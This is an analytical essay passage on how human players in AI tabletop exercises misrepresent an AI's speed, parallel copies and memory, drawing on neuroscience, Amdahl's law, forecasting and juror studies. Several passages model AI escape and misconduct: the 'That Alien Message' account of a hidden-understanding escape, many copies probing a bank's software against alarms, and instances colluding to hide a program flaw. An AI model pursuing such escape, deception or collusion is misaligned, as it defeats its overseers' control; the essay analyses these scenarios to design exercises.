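In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate how many bits of information human behaviour expresses per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which puts the typist at about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister get figures of roughly this size for people who memorise cards in competitions, solve Rubik's cubes or play fast video games. The senses take in far more, about a billion bits a second.

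The same method gives a model writing 65 tokens a second about 240 bits a second, or 24 times the human rate. This is nearly the same calculation as the one behind the figure of 20, because ordinary speech comes to 12.5 bits a second, so it adds little independent support. *Ultra Instinct*, an essay by someone who works at the robot maker 1X, equates 10 bits a second with one token a second, but nearly three tokens is more accurate. A token would carry 10 bits if the model chose among 1,024 equally likely tokens each time, and real text is more predictable than that.

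Some neuroscientists think that 10 bits a second is far too low an estimate for people. In a 2025 reply, *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second*, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue that it leaves out most of what the brain does to control the body, such as the constant adjustments that keep someone upright. That omission hardly matters when a person plays a chatbot, though it would matter a great deal if they were playing a robot.

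A more serious problem with using the number as a speed of thought is that it measures only the choices that come out, not the work that went into them. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of 30 legal moves has expressed about 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second. By this measure, the player would have been thinking hundreds of times faster while typing a shopping list. The measure fails for models in the same way, since a model may write for half an hour to answer yes or no.

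A better way to compare speeds is to time a person and a model on the same task, but this works only for tasks that both can finish. OpenAI says, for example, that Astra can do many time-consuming chores, such as apartment hunting, faster than its user can. Even with a reliable ratio for apartment hunting, a role-player could not infer how much faster the model would be at negotiating a treaty.

### Minds with time to spare

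Philosophers have considered speed-ups much larger than 20. Bostrom uses the term speed superintelligence for a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. The simplest example is a detailed simulation of a human brain on fast hardware. If it ran 10,000 times faster than the original, it could read a book in seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would seem almost frozen to such a mind. Even at 10,000 times our speed, a falling teacup would seem to take more than an hour to reach the floor.

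The definition holds quality fixed and speeds everything up by the same factor, which isolates the effect of speed. No present-day language model fits it, because models have uneven skills and produce raw output only tens or hundreds of times faster than people. The thesis example also assumes that the work is all thought. An afternoon at 10,000 times normal speed is over four years of thinking time, which is plenty for a thesis in pure mathematics. A thesis about how mice age would take much longer than an afternoon, because the mice would still age at their normal rate.

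Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) uses an even larger speed-up. It is set on an Earth where gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140. One night, stars begin to change brightness in a pattern, and people work out that their universe is a simulation and that somebody outside is sending them a message. The senders live much more slowly, so humanity has ages to study each fragment. It deduces the laws of the outer universe and learns to communicate while hiding how much it understands. Finally it persuades somebody outside to mix some proteins, which gives it a foothold there. This all takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the people inside.

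The people in the story represent an AI system, and the senders represent us. Yudkowsky was arguing against the intuition that a machine could not learn much from a small amount of data or act on the world from inside a computer. No real role-player can think for half a billion years between two messages, so the story slows down everybody else. The reader can then imagine a kind of role-play in which the player has enough time to think.

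The story also adds several other advantages. The ratio between its two clocks is about 60 billion, compared with a few hundred for the fastest version of a leading model in the table. The thinker is a civilisation of unusually clever people, so readers cannot separate the effect of speed from those of numbers and intelligence. These people also keep a secret and pursue one project for a hundred thousand times as long as recorded history. An AI could be copied and might well stay on task, but much of its advantage would then come from copying and a stable purpose rather than from speed.

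The assumption most relevant to serial speed is that thought can substitute for new observations. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, at least as one hypothesis among others. That qualification matters because endless thinking can produce every theory that fits three frames, and rank them by simplicity, but cannot distinguish between theories that predict the same three frames. Doing that takes another observation, which may mean waiting for something to happen. The story gets around this partly by making the message very informative and partly by including someone outside who is willing to mix the proteins, a step that happens at the senders' speed however fast the people inside can think.

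### Waiting for the world

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. Let *p* be the share of the original time that goes into the part being speeded up, and let *s* be the factor by which that part gets faster. The whole job then gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a project lasts ten days, with five spent thinking and five spent waiting for laboratory results. If the thinking goes 20 times faster, it takes a quarter of a day, and the whole project takes 5.25 days, which is about 1.9 times as fast. Even if the thinking took no time at all, the project would still take five days, which is only twice as fast.

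| Share of the time that is thinking | Thinking 20 times faster | Thinking 225 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 69.4 | 100 |

The Ultrafast version of GPT-5.6 Sol writes up to 14 times as fast as the standard version, but Cerebras found that it finished a sample of professional tasks, including legal, financial and engineering work, only 5.6 times as fast. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it was 6.9 times as fast. If the model wrote 14 times as fast throughout, Amdahl's law implies that writing took up about 88% of the original time on the professional tasks and 92% on the exam questions. The rest presumably went on things like running programs and waiting for their results. Even a model that wrote instantly would then have finished the professional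 tasks at most about nine times as fast as the standard version. If the model's writing sped up by less than 14 times, writing took up more of the original time and this limit is higher.

An AI agent can do these tasks entirely on a computer. Work that involves people, factories or living things requires much more waiting.

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same, but a fast thinker has good reason to reorganise it. Bostrom expects that a speed superintelligence would prefer to work with digital objects, because physical ones would slow it down. It could also run several experiments at once, or think harder about which experiment to run and so need fewer of them. OpenAI gives a small example from its own work. Its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments at the end of the day and look at the results in the morning. With Ultrafast, OpenAI sees this cycle shortening to several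 rounds within a working day, so some delays that seem to come from the outside world may be due to a slow model.

The law helps show where human slowness matters when someone plays an AI in a tabletop exercise. Suppose the AI can either search for flaws in a bank's software or secretly build a chip factory. The search is nearly all thinking, so a player with half an hour to describe it may fall far short of what the AI would find in the months that a round represents. The factory would take years no matter who planned it, so a facilitator who lets the AI do everything a hundred times faster because it thinks a hundred times faster would overestimate what it can do.

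### Lying against the clock

Slowness can also give a role-player away. In the cat-or-dog game in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, this can happen when the judge gives each debater 15 seconds to list details. The task is very hard for a liar, partly because of the game's rules. The debaters can mark rectangles on the photograph, but the judge sees only the rectangles. At the end, each debater can reveal one pixel, which is the only thing that cannot be a lie.

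In Irving and Askell's example, the photograph shows a puppy. The honest debater marks its long, floppy ear. The liar marks part of the same ear and calls it the pointed ear of a cat. The honest debater replies that an ear at that angle would have part of the head beside it, but there are only bricks there. The liar then has to say that the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. But then there should be an edge where the bricks cover the animal. The honest debater marks a place where there isn't one, and the liar resigns.

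Each new lie had to fit the previous ones as well as the real photograph, because a single pixel could expose it. This work is serial because the liar cannot choose the third lie before knowing what the first two committed them to. The honest debater only has to look at the picture and describe it. In 15 seconds, a person can say fewer than 40 words, and a liar who has to check each one will say fewer still. A model writing 65 tokens a second could produce more than 700 words in that time, if it started at once. It would have time for many more details, though their consistency would depend on how good the model is.

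A machine might also take longer to lie than to tell the truth, because working out a consistent falsehood could take more tokens. But whoever runs the debate can hide the difference from the judge by releasing both answers at the same time. Researchers can partly do the same for human debaters, as in the New York debate experiment, and Irving and Askell suggest letting judges read a finished transcript.

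Hiding the timing in this way caused a problem when Irving and Askell tried it in informal debates about theoretical computer science. They wrote out the first debate with very little input from a layperson, then showed it to several others. Even the layperson who had been present believed the liar, because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking, and so never corrected an easy mistake. In a second debate, one judge asked questions throughout, and other judges read the transcript afterward. This kept most of the benefit of live questions while hiding the pauses from the judges whose verdicts mattered.

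A transcript hides how long the liar took, but the liar still thinks no faster. In ten minutes of preparation, a person can check a lie against a few possible objections, while a fast model could check it against hundreds. Honest debaters would benefit from speed too, since they could search the whole photograph for the most damaging pixel. Nobody can tell from human debates which side would gain more. But people take longer to make up a lie than to tell the truth, so honesty probably has a larger advantage in debates between people than it would between machines.

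### Answering at once

A role-player can also be too fast. People in conversation respond almost as soon as the other person stops talking, and often before. The 2025 essay *Ultra Instinct* puts the natural rhythm of conversation at five to ten exchanges of signals a second. Chatbots of that time took about half a second to begin a reply, and voice systems took between half a second and a second. The essay compares talking to these systems with phoning a friend on a bad line.

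Models that think before they answer are slower to start. In Artificial Analysis' figures, GPT-6 Astra takes about 2.5 seconds to start at its lowest effort setting. The models that start almost immediately are mostly small. The quickest in Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Tiny Aya Global, starts after 0.19 seconds, about as quickly as a person would.

Whether the person or the model is faster therefore depends on the length of the answer. Suppose a person starts after a fifth of a second and talks at 150 words a minute, while Astra starts after 2.5 seconds and then writes 54 tokens a second. The model finishes first unless the answer is shorter than about six words. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting starts after four minutes, so the person could say about 650 words, without any preparation, before the model overtook them.

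People around a negotiating table often say fewer than six words at a time. Somebody says "wait" or "you can't mean that", or notices that the President looks doubtful and presses the point. The role-player can listen, watch faces and think about a reply all at once, and can interrupt halfway through a sentence. Most chatbots receive a message, think and then answer, and they can learn what happened in the room in the meantime only from the next message. A person who plays such a system but joins freely in the discussion has an advantage the system would lack, and may win arguments through timing alone.

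This surplus is one of the easier ones to suppress. A facilitator can limit the AI player to written messages or impose a delay of several seconds. It is harder to know whether the target system would have the delay. An AI of 2027 might use a small, quick model to keep a conversation going while a larger one works on what to say next, and *Ultra Instinct* calls for a new division of labour between the fast and slow parts of models for roughly this purpose. If the scenario is about such a system, forcing the role-player to wait would replace the surplus with a shortfall.

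Wizards who type their replies are usually slower than the software they imitate, but if the same wizards spoke, they would often reply faster than a thinking model could. A designer who tested one assistant both ways might conclude that people find it sluggish in text and responsive in speech, when the finished product could easily be the reverse.

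## Copies: many instances of one mind

Software can compare 2,000 rental listings quickly partly because many copies of one model, meaning instances with the same weights, can take a few listings each. What extra copies add depends on how they differ. Instances given exactly the same input will still write different things, because the software usually picks each token at random, using probabilities that the model calculates. Two instances searching a bank's software for flaws may therefore start in different places. Without that randomness they would write much the same thing, and the second copy would add almost nothing. An operator can make their starting points differ more by giving them different instructions, such as telling one to attack a plan and another to defend it, but they still share whatever training put into the weights and the same gaps.

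People on a team differ much more than copies of one AI do. They went to different schools, did different jobs and learned from different mistakes. Four people told to play copies of one AI still have these differences.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

A company can now put many copies of one model to work at once. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents, all running on the same unreleased model, settled a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. They proved that the equations can break down, giving speeds that grow without limit in a finite time, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Each agent could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

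A group of about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. If all 10,000 had run the whole time, they would have worked 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. The true total is probably lower, because OpenAI moved some agents over from other problems partway through. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens. On the same assumption, each averaged 41 tokens a second, a little slower than the standard speed of a leading model.

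OpenAI started 10,000 instances and gave separate groups different versions of the problem, so some tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others tried to prove the opposite. It also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then took agents off other famous problems, showed them this solution and set them to work on Navier–Stokes. Later it used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them among the groups. The group that succeeded had received ideas this way.

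OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million, or about $7 per agent-hour.

A role-player could not follow a project like this, let alone act it out. The agents sent each other 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need almost four working years to read them.

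### How many copies the hardware can run

Training a leading model takes a huge amount of hardware, which can then run many instances of the finished model. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects that by about 2027 the hardware used to train a model could run millions of instances of it.

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives figures that help explain why extra copies are so cheap to run in one batch. To produce a token with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, chips have to read 500 gigabytes from memory, but one reading serves every instance in the batch. Each instance also needs its own stored record of what it has read and written, which takes up about 0.28 gigabytes for 8,500 tokens.

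In an idealised calculation for a rack of 72 chips, increasing the number of instances from 100 to 800 makes each one take only about 38% longer to write the same text. Above roughly 870 instances, the chips are calculating as fast as they can, and adding more instances slows all the others in proportion. If each instance has 25,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000, the chips reach this limit at only 130 instances. An agent in the middle of a long task therefore uses far more computing capacity than one that has just started.

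Epoch AI adjusted the calculation to fit real measurements, then applied it to the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips that existed at the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. It assumed that every chip ran Kimi K2.6 and that each user got at least 35 tokens a second. Dividing the total output by 35 gives the largest number of instances that could run at once.

| Input per request (tokens) | Total output (tokens a second) | Instances at 35 tokens a second |
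| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

The bottom row is probably the best guide to agents that work for hours on one task. Even that may be too high for the strongest models, because Epoch AI guesses that Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of the memory that limits chip production to estimate how many chips could be made from 2025 to 2027. They then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. With today's best models, agents running day and night would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so this is roughly 33 million to 167 million agents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a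 cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, a figure that Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls the upper bound.

These estimates count the whole world's new chips, including some that may have to wait for a data centre. No single AI would get them all. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. But Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, so a number written into a game scenario will soon be out of date.

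Estimating how many human workers a given number of agents could replace is much harder. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* gave a 2025 estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. One method divided OpenAI's output of 19 trillion tokens a day by the 240,000 tokens a person would get through in eight hours of thinking at 380 words a minute, which gave 80 million workers. The other method used the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks of known length, and gave between 2.4 million and 24 million. The first result depends heavily on the assumed speed of human thought. With Korba's figure of 4,000 words a minute for inner speech, it would drop below 8 million.

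### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest thing to do with copies is to have them all try the same task. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose one search of the bank's software has a 1% chance of finding a serious flaw. If 500 instances each search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3%. A role-player who is as good as one instance and searches once will find nothing 99% of the time.

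This makes a role-player's failures even less reassuring. For 500 copies to have less than a 5% chance of even one success, each copy's chance must be below about 0.01%. To show with 95% confidence that a role-player's chance is that low, researchers would need to watch about 29,000 sessions without a single success.

The formula also assumes that failed attempts do no harm to later ones. This is reasonable for a mathematical proof, but less so for an attack on a bank, where a failure may set off an alarm. Let *d* be the chance that a failed attempt leads the bank to block all further attempts. If copies try one after another, the chance that one gets in before the bank shuts them out is at most

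*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

With *p* and *d* both at 1%, this is about 50%, however many copies there are. With *d* at 10%, it is 9%. But if the copies all try at the same moment, the alarm comes too late and the original formula applies again. A person can make 20 attempts in an afternoon, but not all at once.

### Problems that defeat every copy

A 1% average success rate can result from very different sets of problems. Each copy might have a 1% chance on every problem, or 40% of the problems might be impossible for the model and each copy might have a 1.67% chance on each of the others.

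| Copies | Solved if every problem has a 1% chance | Solved if 40% of problems are impossible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.3% |
| 100 | 63% | 49% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 60% |

Researchers who tested the model ten times per problem could hardly tell these cases apart, but the difference is very large with 500 copies. If 40% of the problems are too hard for every copy, adding more copies cannot raise the share solved above 60%.

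Bay and Yearick (2026) prove a general version of this in *When More Sampling Hurts*. When problems vary in difficulty, putting the average success rate into the formula overestimates the share of problems that the copies will solve between them. In the data they analysed, repeated attempts at the same problem were close to independent, so the formula works well for a single problem whose *p* is known.

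Bay and Yearick also show that progress can be slow even when no problem is impossible. If success rates follow a common family of distributions, the unsolved share eventually shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−α), where α is small if many problems are very hard. If α were 0.3, for example, halving the number of unsolved problems would take ten times as many copies.

A small team of people might solve problems that 10,000 copies could not, because people usually don't all get stuck on the same problems. If five people each couldn't solve a random 40% of problems, chosen independently for each person, all five would fail on only about 1%. A real team would do worse than that, because real people's weaknesses overlap.

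### How much do models' mistakes overlap?

Several studies have compared the mistakes of different models. Instances of a single model presumably overlap even more, since they have the same weights.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time on one collection of tests. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, even though neither company has publicly described a direct connection between the models. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so consulting several of them may be less useful for catching the mistakes they still make.

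*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Voting among copies of one model can go wrong in the same way. Suppose each instance has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 60% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. Adding votes then makes the wrong answer more likely to win, because a single instance is right 40% of the time, a majority of 11 about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time. But there is a 99.6% chance that at least one of 11 instances gives the right answer, so a reliable way to recognise the right answer would solve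 the problem.

Copies are therefore most useful where answers are easy to check. The Navier–Stokes agents were working on a problem whose solution a computer could verify, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in a form that the proof checker Lean could read. Agents can also test software by running it and a stolen password by trying to log in with it. No similar test can show whether a foreign government will back down in a crisis, so 10,000 opinions from one model may be little more useful than one.

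### Four forecasters or ten thousand copies

For forecasts, we can roughly estimate how much more another opinion adds. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means that one model's errors don't help predict the other's and 1 means that they rise and fall together. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training barely changed the average. Correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

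Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information such overlapping opinions contain, which Bay and Yearick apply to repeated answers from one model. If *n* equally good forecasters all have the same error correlation ρ with one another, averaging their forecasts is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to 1.3. Four people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.5. So if copies of one model make errors at least as correlated as those of the three different models, four people gain more from pooling their forecasts than 10,000 copies would.

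These numbers may overstate the contrast. When an event that everyone thought 90% likely fails to happen, all the forecasters miss by the same amount, even if they never spoke and reasoned in different ways. Some of the correlation therefore comes from the questions. The human range also came from earlier research rather than from the same 568 questions. A model may also be so much better than the individual people that it wins without averaging.

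### Sharing work

Copies can pass information to each other more accurately than people can. One instance can send another a file with every word intact. An operator can also process a long briefing once and start every instance from the stored result, whereas people each have to read it. At 250 words a minute, a 100,000-word briefing takes almost seven hours to read. In one of Adler's 30-minute rounds, a player who did nothing else could read 7,500 words.

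The difficulty comes when copies need to combine their findings. Five people can form 10 pairs, but 10,000 agents can form about 50 million, so the agents cannot all talk to one another. A single agent also could not read everything the others wrote. An input window of a million tokens, about the largest that leading models offered in May 2026, would hold less than a hundred-thousandth of the text the Navier–Stokes agents produced. Those agents seem to have worked alone most of the time, since they sent about one message for every 36,000 words they wrote.

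Large groups therefore rely on summaries, which leave things out and can spread errors. If a summary includes the mistaken judgment that an approach is hopeless, every instance that reads it may drop the approach. A team of people can make this mistake too, but someone who tried the approach in an earlier job may object. It probably helped that OpenAI let its groups explore separately before sharing ideas, because attempts that start from the same summary are more likely to fail in the same way.

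Copies also make poor reviewers of each other's work. If one instance leaves a security hole in a program because it does not recognise the danger, a second instance reviewing the program will probably miss it too. Different instructions may help, since an instance told to look for holes will read more carefully than one told to finish the program, but they help much less if the model lacks the knowledge to see the hole.

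### Coordinating without messages

People can sometimes coordinate without talking by guessing what others will find obvious. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone if they had not agreed on a place, and a majority chose Grand Central Station. Copies ought to be good at this, because an instance can use its own choice to predict what another instance will probably do with the same weights and information. The models in the Colombian law tests were not copies of one another, yet they agreed on wrong answers without seeing one another's choices.

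Copies are less likely to coordinate successfully when more of them have to agree. Suppose each instance chooses the most obvious meeting place 90% of the time. Two copies will both go there 81% of the time, but ten will all go there only 35% of the time. Even at 99%, 10,000 copies would practically never all go there. A plan that needs only two instances to act alike, such as one instance hiding a flaw in a program and another choosing to overlook it, is therefore much more plausible than one that needs thousands to do so. Instances that have read different things may also disagree about what is obvious.

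Thinking alike is a disadvantage when copies have to do different things. Suppose 500 instances must search 500 files and cannot communicate. If they all pick the file that looks most suspicious, they search one file 500 times. If each picks at random, they cover about 63% of the files, because many choose the same ones. The operator can easily prevent this by numbering the instances and the files and telling each instance to take the file with its number. Four people around a table would agree on who takes which files in a few seconds.

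### Several people playing one AI

An organiser might respond by having four people play the AI instead of one. In a 30-minute round, they can do two hours of work in total. If the round represents three months, 10,000 agents running day and night would do about 22 million hours. A larger group would narrow the gap only slightly and would add more variety that the copies lack.

The organiser could also let the players describe a plan and then rule that 10,000 copies carry it out. This makes sense for searching a bank's software, as long as one copy has some chance of finding the flaw. It makes much less sense for predicting how the President will react. The four players may already do that better than the copies would, because one has worked in government, another thinks the plan is silly, and they talk each other out of a mistake that all the copies would have made.

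The players' loyalties are also likely to differ. Large human conspiracies tend to fail partly because any member might give the plan away. Suppose the AI's plan requires secrecy, and each player has an independent 5% chance of revealing it. The chance that nobody does is 81% with four players, 36% with 20, and less than 1% with 100.

The same reasoning may not apply to copies. If training has given a model a firm disposition to report such plans, almost any instance would report this one, and it would fail at once. Without that disposition, adding instances may hardly increase the risk of exposure. Differences in what the instances have read could still lead some to act differently, and it is also unclear whether they would treat one another as the same self. But an audience that watches four players argue until one confesses to the President could easily conclude that a plot among 10,000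 copies would fail in the same way.

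## Memory: people cannot reset, and cannot recall exactly

An operator who cannot run 500 copies of a model at once can run one instance 500 times and reset it after each run. The last run begins with no more knowledge of the bank's software than the first. A person who searched the same software 500 times would know it very well by the end, but still couldn't write out most of it from memory. An instance with the code in its context window can copy any line exactly, even on its first run. How much a role-player's memory differs from the target system's depends on which kinds of memory that system has.

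### Four kinds of memory

Training puts knowledge into the weights. Most of it is general, such as how French grammar works or what a contract usually contains, though the weights also hold some texts word for word. This knowledge stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff. A reset does not change the weights, so an instance that starts again still has its knowledge of contract law but has no information about the client.

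Text stays exact while it is in the context window. When a task outgrows the window, the surrounding software has to drop some of the older text or replace it with a summary.

Software can also save notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or an agent's list of what it has already tried, and load them into a later context window. A note keeps its exact wording, but it contains only what seemed worth saving at the time, and it helps only if the software loads it when it is needed.

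Finally, a system could learn by changing its weights while in use, roughly as people do all the time. Deployed models rarely do this. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* stated that deployed models "remain largely static" and have a fixed knowledge cutoff. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what a model has already learned.

In *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), Google researchers propose a two-step "sleep" phase to get around this. The first step, knowledge seeding, moves what the model has learned in its context window into weights that change slowly. In the second, dreaming, the model trains on material it generated, which is meant to improve its abilities without too much damage to old ones. The method improved results on tests of long-context understanding, absorbing new knowledge, reasoning from a few examples and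 continual learning. It is still research and not a feature of products people use.

| Kind of memory | How exact it is | What a reset does | Deployed systems in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights from training | Mostly approximate, with some text word for word | Nothing | All language models |
| Context window | Exact until software drops or summarises the text | Empties it | All language models |
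| Saved notes | Exact, but only for what was saved | Removes them, if the reset is complete | Many chatbots and agents |
| Learning that changes the weights during use | Approximate | Would have to restore the old weights | Hardly any |

A facilitator who tells a player that "the AI has no memory of the last round" has therefore left out whether the AI kept notes. An agent that starts each round with an empty context window and a folder of its own notes is a very different character from one that starts with nothing, and both kinds exist.

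### When people are told to forget

A wizard who has just watched one user misread a menu must treat the next user as if that had not happened. Someone who plays two instances that have had no contact must keep what one knows out of the other's decisions. Judges make a similar demand when they tell jurors to disregard inadmissible testimony they have just heard, and psychologists have repeatedly tested whether jurors can do so.

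*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favoured, and telling jurors to ignore it did not remove the effect. Temple Law's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes the paper's conclusion that the remaining effect was small but "quite robust". It appeared whether the evidence helped the defence or the prosecution. With prosecution evidence, the instruction worked less well if the judge gave no reason or said only that the evidence had been obtained illegally.

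The Temple Law article comes from a legal brief, which argued that a court should cut a detective's opinions out of a recorded interrogation instead of telling jurors to ignore them, and it makes the strongest case it can. The law professor David Sklansky (2013) argued that such instructions probably do work, though imperfectly. The article cites his line that they "do not work", but he was describing the common view. A small effect that remains after the instructions fits his own view quite well.

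Some jurors may also be able to ignore the evidence but choose not to. If you have heard a man confess to a theft, you may think it wrong to let him go because the police lacked a warrant. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which mock jurors convicted more often when the judge excluded a wiretap as illegal than when the judge excluded it as unreliable. A role-player has no such concern about justice and normally wants to follow the instruction, so the jury studies probably overstate how much a role-player would fail when trying to ignore something.

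Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, came closest to testing this. Their 1,432 American participants listened to about five minutes of evidence about an employee accused of stealing $5,200 from a safe. Each side had six pieces of evidence, chosen to make the verdict hard. Some participants also heard about an unauthorised wiretap in which the defendant admitted the theft. Some of these participants got no instruction, and the others got one of four. One of the four came very close to asking people to act out their own ignorance, by offering them a 50-cent bonus for giving the same verdict as the majority of people who had never heard about the wiretap.

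The percentages below follow from the odds that Engel and colleagues report.

| What participants heard | Share voting guilty |
| --- | --- |
| No wiretap | 56% |
| Wiretap, with no instruction | 94% |
| Wiretap, and an instruction to disregard it | 82% |
| Wiretap, and an explanation that it violated the defendant's rights | 83% |
| Wiretap, and a request to make an effort because ignoring it is hard | 75% |
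| Wiretap, and a bonus for matching people who had not heard it | 75% |

Every instruction helped, and the best two removed about half of the increase. The bonus result is hard to interpret because 56% of the people who had not heard the wiretap voted guilty, which made guilty the majority verdict. Anybody who predicted that correctly would have voted guilty to earn the 50 cents, so perfect performance would have produced 100% guilty votes rather than 56%. The request to make an effort doesn't have this problem and produced almost the same result, so I put more weight on it as evidence that people who try to set something aside only partly succeed.

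Which facts people have to ignore also matters. In five other versions of the experiment, hearing a co-worker or police officer reveal past suspicions or convictions did not detectably raise the share of guilty votes. The journal version, *Who is afraid of the pink elephant?* (2026), says only that the experiments "failed to show" a bias. With about 80 people in each group, they could have missed a small one. Among participants who heard about a past conviction and were asked to make an effort to ignore it, only about 40% voted guilty, compared with 56% of those who had never heard of it. That difference could be due to chance, since it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. If real, it would fit the pattern among people who fake an impairment, who often hold back too much.

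Sandberg and colleagues also used an old conviction, in a case about a shooting in a bar. Among 624 participants, the rate of guilty verdicts was 43.5% for those who never heard about the conviction, 44.7% for those who heard about it without objection, and 46.5% for those the judge told to disregard it. These differences could easily be due to chance. Because the old conviction had so little effect on verdicts, we can't tell from this result whether people are able to ignore such evidence.

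A fourth group got the judge's instruction and four extra measures. They promised at the start to disregard inadmissible evidence, gave advice for future jurors, heard why the conviction was inadmissible, and heard the defence lawyer suggest that the prosecution had mentioned it because its case was weak. Only 37.2% of them found the defendant guilty, a lower rate than among people who had never heard of the conviction. Sandberg and colleagues present this as an early sign that the measures help jurors disregard evidence. However, the lawyer's remark is also an argument for the defence, so it could reduce guilty verdicts without helping anybody disregard the conviction. The difference from the group given the ordinary instruction was only just significant, and only on a test that assumed its direction in advance.

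Professional training does not seem to solve the problem. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, by Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, reports experiments in which judges also struggled to disregard what they were not supposed to know.

A role-player who starts a task again may have to ignore everything they learned on the first attempt, which is harder than a juror's task of disregarding one fact when reaching a verdict. Suppose someone playing an AI finds a flaw in the bank's login page, and the organiser asks them to search again as a reset instance. Whether they go straight to the login page or deliberately avoid it, they are using what they learned. A reset instance would be exactly as likely to look there as it was the first time.

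Because a person remembers earlier attempts, ten sessions with one person are not ten samples of what a reset instance would do. As an invented example, suppose an instance has a 5% chance of success and the operator resets it after each attempt. Its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 40%. If a person also starts at 5% but gains two percentage points with each attempt, their chance is 78%.

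### Ten minutes each

The obvious alternative to asking people to forget is to replace them. The research organisation Ought tried this with programmers in late 2018. It was studying factored cognition, the idea that people or machines can solve a hard problem by splitting it into small pieces that somebody can work on without understanding the whole. If that works, a powerful AI system could be made from many short pieces of work, each done by a system that imitates a person thinking for a few minutes.

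The programmers worked on puzzles from the website Project Euler, which require some mathematics and a working program. One example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The organisers thought a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for a typical problem. In the relay, each player had ten minutes. The first saw only the problem, and wrote notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then a new player, who had seen none of this, took over both. The relay ended when somebody got the right answer, which the website could check automatically.

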